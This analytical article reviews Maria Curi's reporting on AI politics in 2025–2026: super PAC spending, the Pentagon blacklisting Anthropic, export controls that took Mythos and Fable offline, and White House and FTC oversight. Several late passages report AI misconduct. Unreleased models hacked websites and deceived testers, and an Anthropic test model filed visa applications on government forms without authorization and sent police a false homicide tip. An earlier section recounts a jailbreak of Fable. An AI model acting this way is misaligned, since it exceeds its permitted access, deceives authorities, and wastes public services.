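Axios (2025) reported in March that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Jack Clark would meet privately with congressional Republicans and committees to argue for stronger export controls on technology. The deadline for comments on the White House's AI action plan was approaching.

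A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on new models that could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic had withheld one of these models, Mythos Preview, from public release. Such briefings give Congress information it needs, but they also make it depend on the companies to explain products it may want to regulate.

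### Leading the Future

The industry's main election group is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It supports candidates from both parties who want one federal policy on AI instead of separate state rules. In October 2025 it set up a nonprofit, Build American AI, to run issue ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million by spring and did not have to disclose its donors.

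On 30 January 2026, Curi reported that the super PAC had raised more than $125 million and had more than $70 million in cash, citing a news release that she saw first. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI, a16z cash flows to AI super PAC* has a copy of the story.

Federal filings released the same day show much less. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million and held $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) also noted the gap between the group's claims and its filings.

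The most likely explanation is that the group counted pledges. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the super PAC took in another $25 million, all from the firm and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Brockman was planning to give a second $25 million. These gifts would add up to $100 million, the amount the group had announced in 2025. Pledges can't explain the difference in cash on hand, though money held by the nonprofit might.

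Brockman never gave the second $25 million. He told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to do so and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). A week later, on 7 October, Curi wrote that he had "pulled" a $25 million donation out of the group, which sounds like a refund. Her next story, on 14 October, correctly called it a planned second donation and attributed the decision partly to a revolt inside OpenAI. Her 7 October story also repeated that the group had raised more than $140 million, a total it had announced by April. If that total included Brockman's unpaid pledge, it was now too high.

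Leading the Future says it wants AI regulated at the federal level. In May 2026 it endorsed three Democrats, Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, who had all said AI needs rules. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework". In April, advocacy groups had urged Democrats to reject the super PAC's support.

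Its record on state laws is harder to reconcile with that position. It spent millions against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress to Micah Lasher in June. It then endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, a year after it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption. By then, OpenAI had suggested that state laws like New York's could be a model for federal ones. By late October, AI super PACs had changed tactics because of a backlash in both parties, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

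### The money on the other side

Anthropic funds the opposition, giving $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety and transparency. The nonprofit has three affiliated super PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. The Democratic one, Jobs and Democracy PAC, backed Bores and by mid-April had also spent about $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman.

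In June, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). If so, about $60 million came from other donors. The law does not require the group to name them, which is awkward for an organization that campaigns for transparency and means outsiders can't check the $80 million against federal filings.

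The filings do cover the super PACs. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan one, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). At the end of June, the three super PACs together had about $2.1 million in cash, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million.

Axios concluded that safety groups had raised far less than the industry. That is true of the super PACs, but it overstates the gap between the two sides because most of the safety groups' money was in the nonprofit. The nonprofit had given nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter alone.

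On 14 October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood, an AI safety research organization. One donor, Jacob Eliosoff, runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, whose wider movement tries to work out how to do the most good. He said he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he feared that politicians would stay silent if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might attack them.

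Leading the Future replied that any AI law will need 60 votes in the Senate, so people who are serious about safety should build a broad coalition. By then, the group had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

The $48 million total is useful only as a rough estimate. Curi didn't say who did the analysis, and the total seems to mix money raised with money spent. It includes Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, and for that group she reported only the $11.7 million its super PAC and nonprofit had raised. If the analysis counted both gifts to a group and the group's spending, it counted some money twice.

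An industry total to compare it with is also hard to find. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. But it counted Anthropic as part of the industry, so the two totals may overlap.

Guardrails Alliance had given Curi another exclusive a week earlier. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the group would spend $1.2 million on ads against three House candidates whom Leading the Future supported: Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California. The same morning, Semafor published an exclusive, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), about a letter from Guardrails Action, apparently a sister group. The letter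 warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. The timing suggests that the groups planned the publicity and gave each reporter a different exclusive.

Some Democrats objected that opposing fellow Democrats could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. That concern doesn't apply to Gomez's race, where his opponent was a democratic socialist, but it could in other districts. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that the midterms would test whether candidates who took AI industry money and opposed regulation lost, and whether people saw this as a central reason they lost. The second is much harder to establish. In July, after months of primaries, Axios had found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

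## What has she reported about the White House, the Pentagon and the AI companies?

Curi's early coverage of presidential AI policy was largely about what it meant for Congress, including Schumer's response to President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the effect of President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 on the CREATE AI Act. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and for more than a year the White House mostly tried to remove limits on AI companies. By May 2026, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Much of that change came through confrontations with Anthropic.

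### "All lawful purposes"

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in the summer of 2025, and Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks. The two sides then argued over terms for months. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to loosen its usual rules but would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*.

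A senior official told Axios that both categories had large gray areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. The argument for the surveillance limit was that the law predates this technology. The Pentagon can already collect people's social media posts and concealed carry permits, and AI could help it learn much more from them. A promise to follow the law would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

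On 16 February 2026, Dave Lawler, Curi and Mike Allen reported in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was "close" to cutting ties with Anthropic and designating it a supply chain risk, a penalty usually reserved for foreign adversaries. They cited an unnamed senior Pentagon official, who said the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand". Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on the record only that the relationship was under review. Anthropic described the talks as productive.

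The threat was real. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Until then, there was reason to suspect a bluff, because an official who threatens a company through a reporter may be bargaining, and another source had told the three reporters that senior defense officials welcomed the chance for a public fight.

If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either apply the label or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to prioritize defense contracts, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential. "We need them and we need them now," a defense official told Axios.

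The next day, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic* described this as a sign that the Pentagon was leaning toward the label. Amodei refused the terms on 26 February. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

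The 16 February story was right about the label eleven days early, but less reliable on how far the punishment would reach. It did not predict a government-wide ban, and it gave two versions of what the label would do to contractors. According to its opening sentence, anyone who wanted to do business with the military would have to cut ties with Anthropic. According to a later passage, contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work. The difference matters a great deal to Anthropic, whose customers include most of the largest US businesses. Hegseth claimed the broader power, and Anthropic rejected his claim. The Associated Press later described a narrower effect, a bar on using Anthropic's products for Defense Department work.

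Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted the designation. According to a single unnamed source, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If so, the argument about surveillance concerned a specific use, not a remote possibility. The article includes no Pentagon response to this claim. It also reported that the Pentagon was already moving on to OpenAI, which had similar limits, and this makes it harder to believe that the limits alone explain the punishment.

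The senior official also told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, the software firm through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. The official thought the question implied disapproval. Anthropic flatly denied discussing specific operations, and Amodei repeated the denial to Hegseth in person, so the claim remains unsettled.

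### Where the Pentagon case stands

Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials had told Axios in February that disentangling Claude would be painful, and they seem to have been right. On 11 September, after that deadline had passed, the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

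The Pentagon used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the other, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

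The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request, Vincent reported on 21 October. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

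### The June export controls

While the lawsuits went on, the White House began to repair its relationship with Anthropic. It had decided the company's most advanced models were too powerful to ignore, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The most important was Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public.

Officials were also planning to test models before governments or the public used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a proposal for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, then said on the record that testing under a planned executive order would "really quite likely" extend to all AI companies. He left unclear whether the testing would be mandatory.

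Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, on 9 June. Two days later, Amazon, an Anthropic investor and partner, told the administration that its researchers had jailbroken the new model, bypassing its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) recounts the events of Friday, 12 June, hour by hour. Officials spent the morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to a source at the company. At about 5:30 p.m., Anthropic received a letter putting both models under export controls, and by 10 p.m. users had lost access.

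Export controls normally keep technology out of other countries. These controls also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including many of Anthropic's employees, so the company took the models offline for everyone.

Curi's Axios author page lists two stories from the following days. The first, on 14 June, was a scoop that Anthropic was flying staff to Washington to repair relations. The next day, a source close to Anthropic also told the Washington Examiner that the company had sent senior technical staff (*Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, 2026).

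The second, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), named three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, and reported that they would meet the Commerce Department. It attributed the whole episode to Anthropic and the administration being unable to communicate. "It's like they just speak in different languages," said a source familiar with the administration's thinking. An administration official said some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now felt betrayed.

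Anthropic's answers in the article conflict with the officials' account on basic facts. Officials said the company had failed to honor a recent executive order on cybersecurity and knew that a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had said only that the government knew of the release and did not object. The source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything about Amazon's report, while the source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to fix the problem.

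Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called the article the "best collection of behind-the-scenes gossip" he had seen on the dispute, and noted how many unnamed sources it had. The article is good evidence of how angry officials were but weaker evidence of why they acted, because officials who had just shut down a popular product had an interest in blaming the company's attitude.

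Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The "They screwed us" article also mentioned a Chinese connection, but as the reason for an earlier threat of export controls. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company whose access Anthropic had withdrawn without needing a threat.

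Export controls restrict access by foreigners, but a jailbreak works just as well for Americans, so Semafor's explanation fits the choice of export controls better. But Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) later reported that when Amodei told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the controls may have been just the quickest tool available for taking the models offline.

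The technical grounds are also in dispute. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. The researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask. Other experts wrote to the administration that rival models had the same weakness. A US official countered that the government had run its own tests. The official said the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency then rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate and demanded more.

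The models returned on 1 July, after three weeks of engineering work and the agencies' approval of the changes, so poor personal relations can't be the full explanation. They do help explain why the government acted within a day and used such a blunt measure, and sources in the 15 June article argued roughly the same. On 19 June, Axios published an exclusive, also listed on Curi's author page, in which Trump said that Anthropic had been a national security threat.

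A person familiar with the matter told Axios on 13 June that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime". That was a good forecast. In early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to the government every day, and by October the Commerce Department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though officials still called these reviews voluntary.

### The Super Intelligence Force

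Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (9 September 2026) reported that the review system included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that their models caused before release. The White House also planned to keep the framework secret, and even the companies it consulted were largely relying on memory. Over the next few weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

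Trump responded with the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force with 120 days to make recommendations. Curi interviewed one of its co-chairs, Scott Kupor, for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), published on 6 October. Kupor came from Silicon Valley and runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. He argued that fixed rules would quickly become obsolete and might have unintended consequences. He suggested that one possible result of the task force's work was to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials also hoped that outside audits and reports to company boards would discipline the AI companies, because misleading a board or investors can break securities law.

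Curi expected rival camps in the administration to fight over any new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and Emil Michael worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. She thought Jay Clayton, Trump's director of national intelligence and AI czar, would hold the group together. Kupor conceded that people had different views but insisted there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win the AI race.

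Three days later the task force sounded much less patient. It told all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force's leaders said in a statement they gave only to Axios.

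The cause was Anthropic's disclosure that one of its test models had filled in the State Department's public web form and submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August. A department official said it had processed none of them and that the model had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic published a report that evening confirming several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, but gave no details about the other government agencies involved.

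The task force called this use of government systems "fraudulent". The State Department did not describe a break-in, though the word "breaches" in Axios' headline suggests one. The incidents were still serious because a model under test had acted on real public services without permission and, in the visa case, the department did not hear about it for months. Anthropic told the task force that it had discovered the incidents only in late September.

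"Mandate" also needs a qualification because, as Curi and colleagues pointed out, the task force did not explain how it would enforce the requirement or punish a company that did not report. They printed the full statement, which mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but no law or regulation that makes reporting compulsory. After June, however, no AI company could assume that the administration needed a new law to hurt it. The task force's co-chairs include Michael, who called Amodei a "liar" during the Pentagon dispute, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC.

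Curi's former co-author Gold followed up in Semafor on 13 October, calling the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. Semafor's summary attributed the account of the visa applications to a State Department spokesman. That gives the central fact of the Axios exclusive a second, more official source, but it doesn't show whether the government can enforce the directive.

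### The FTC's demands

The FTC does have legal power to demand evidence. Its investigation was already public when Curi began reporting on it. On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) wrote in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was investigating the two companies and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and would probably demand information within weeks.

In *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), published on 15 October, Curi reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each received more than 50 pages of demands from the FTC the day before. The agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy for an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. Her source also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

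On 26 October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed to Maria Curi that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as she reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic began pitching investors that day on one of the largest stock market listings in history. In its filing for the listing, the company warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

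Curi wrote that the administration's focus on Anthropic "appears to confirm" the warning about scrutiny. But Anthropic may not have been the only target. Although the FTC had named no other company, the spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but would not give details.
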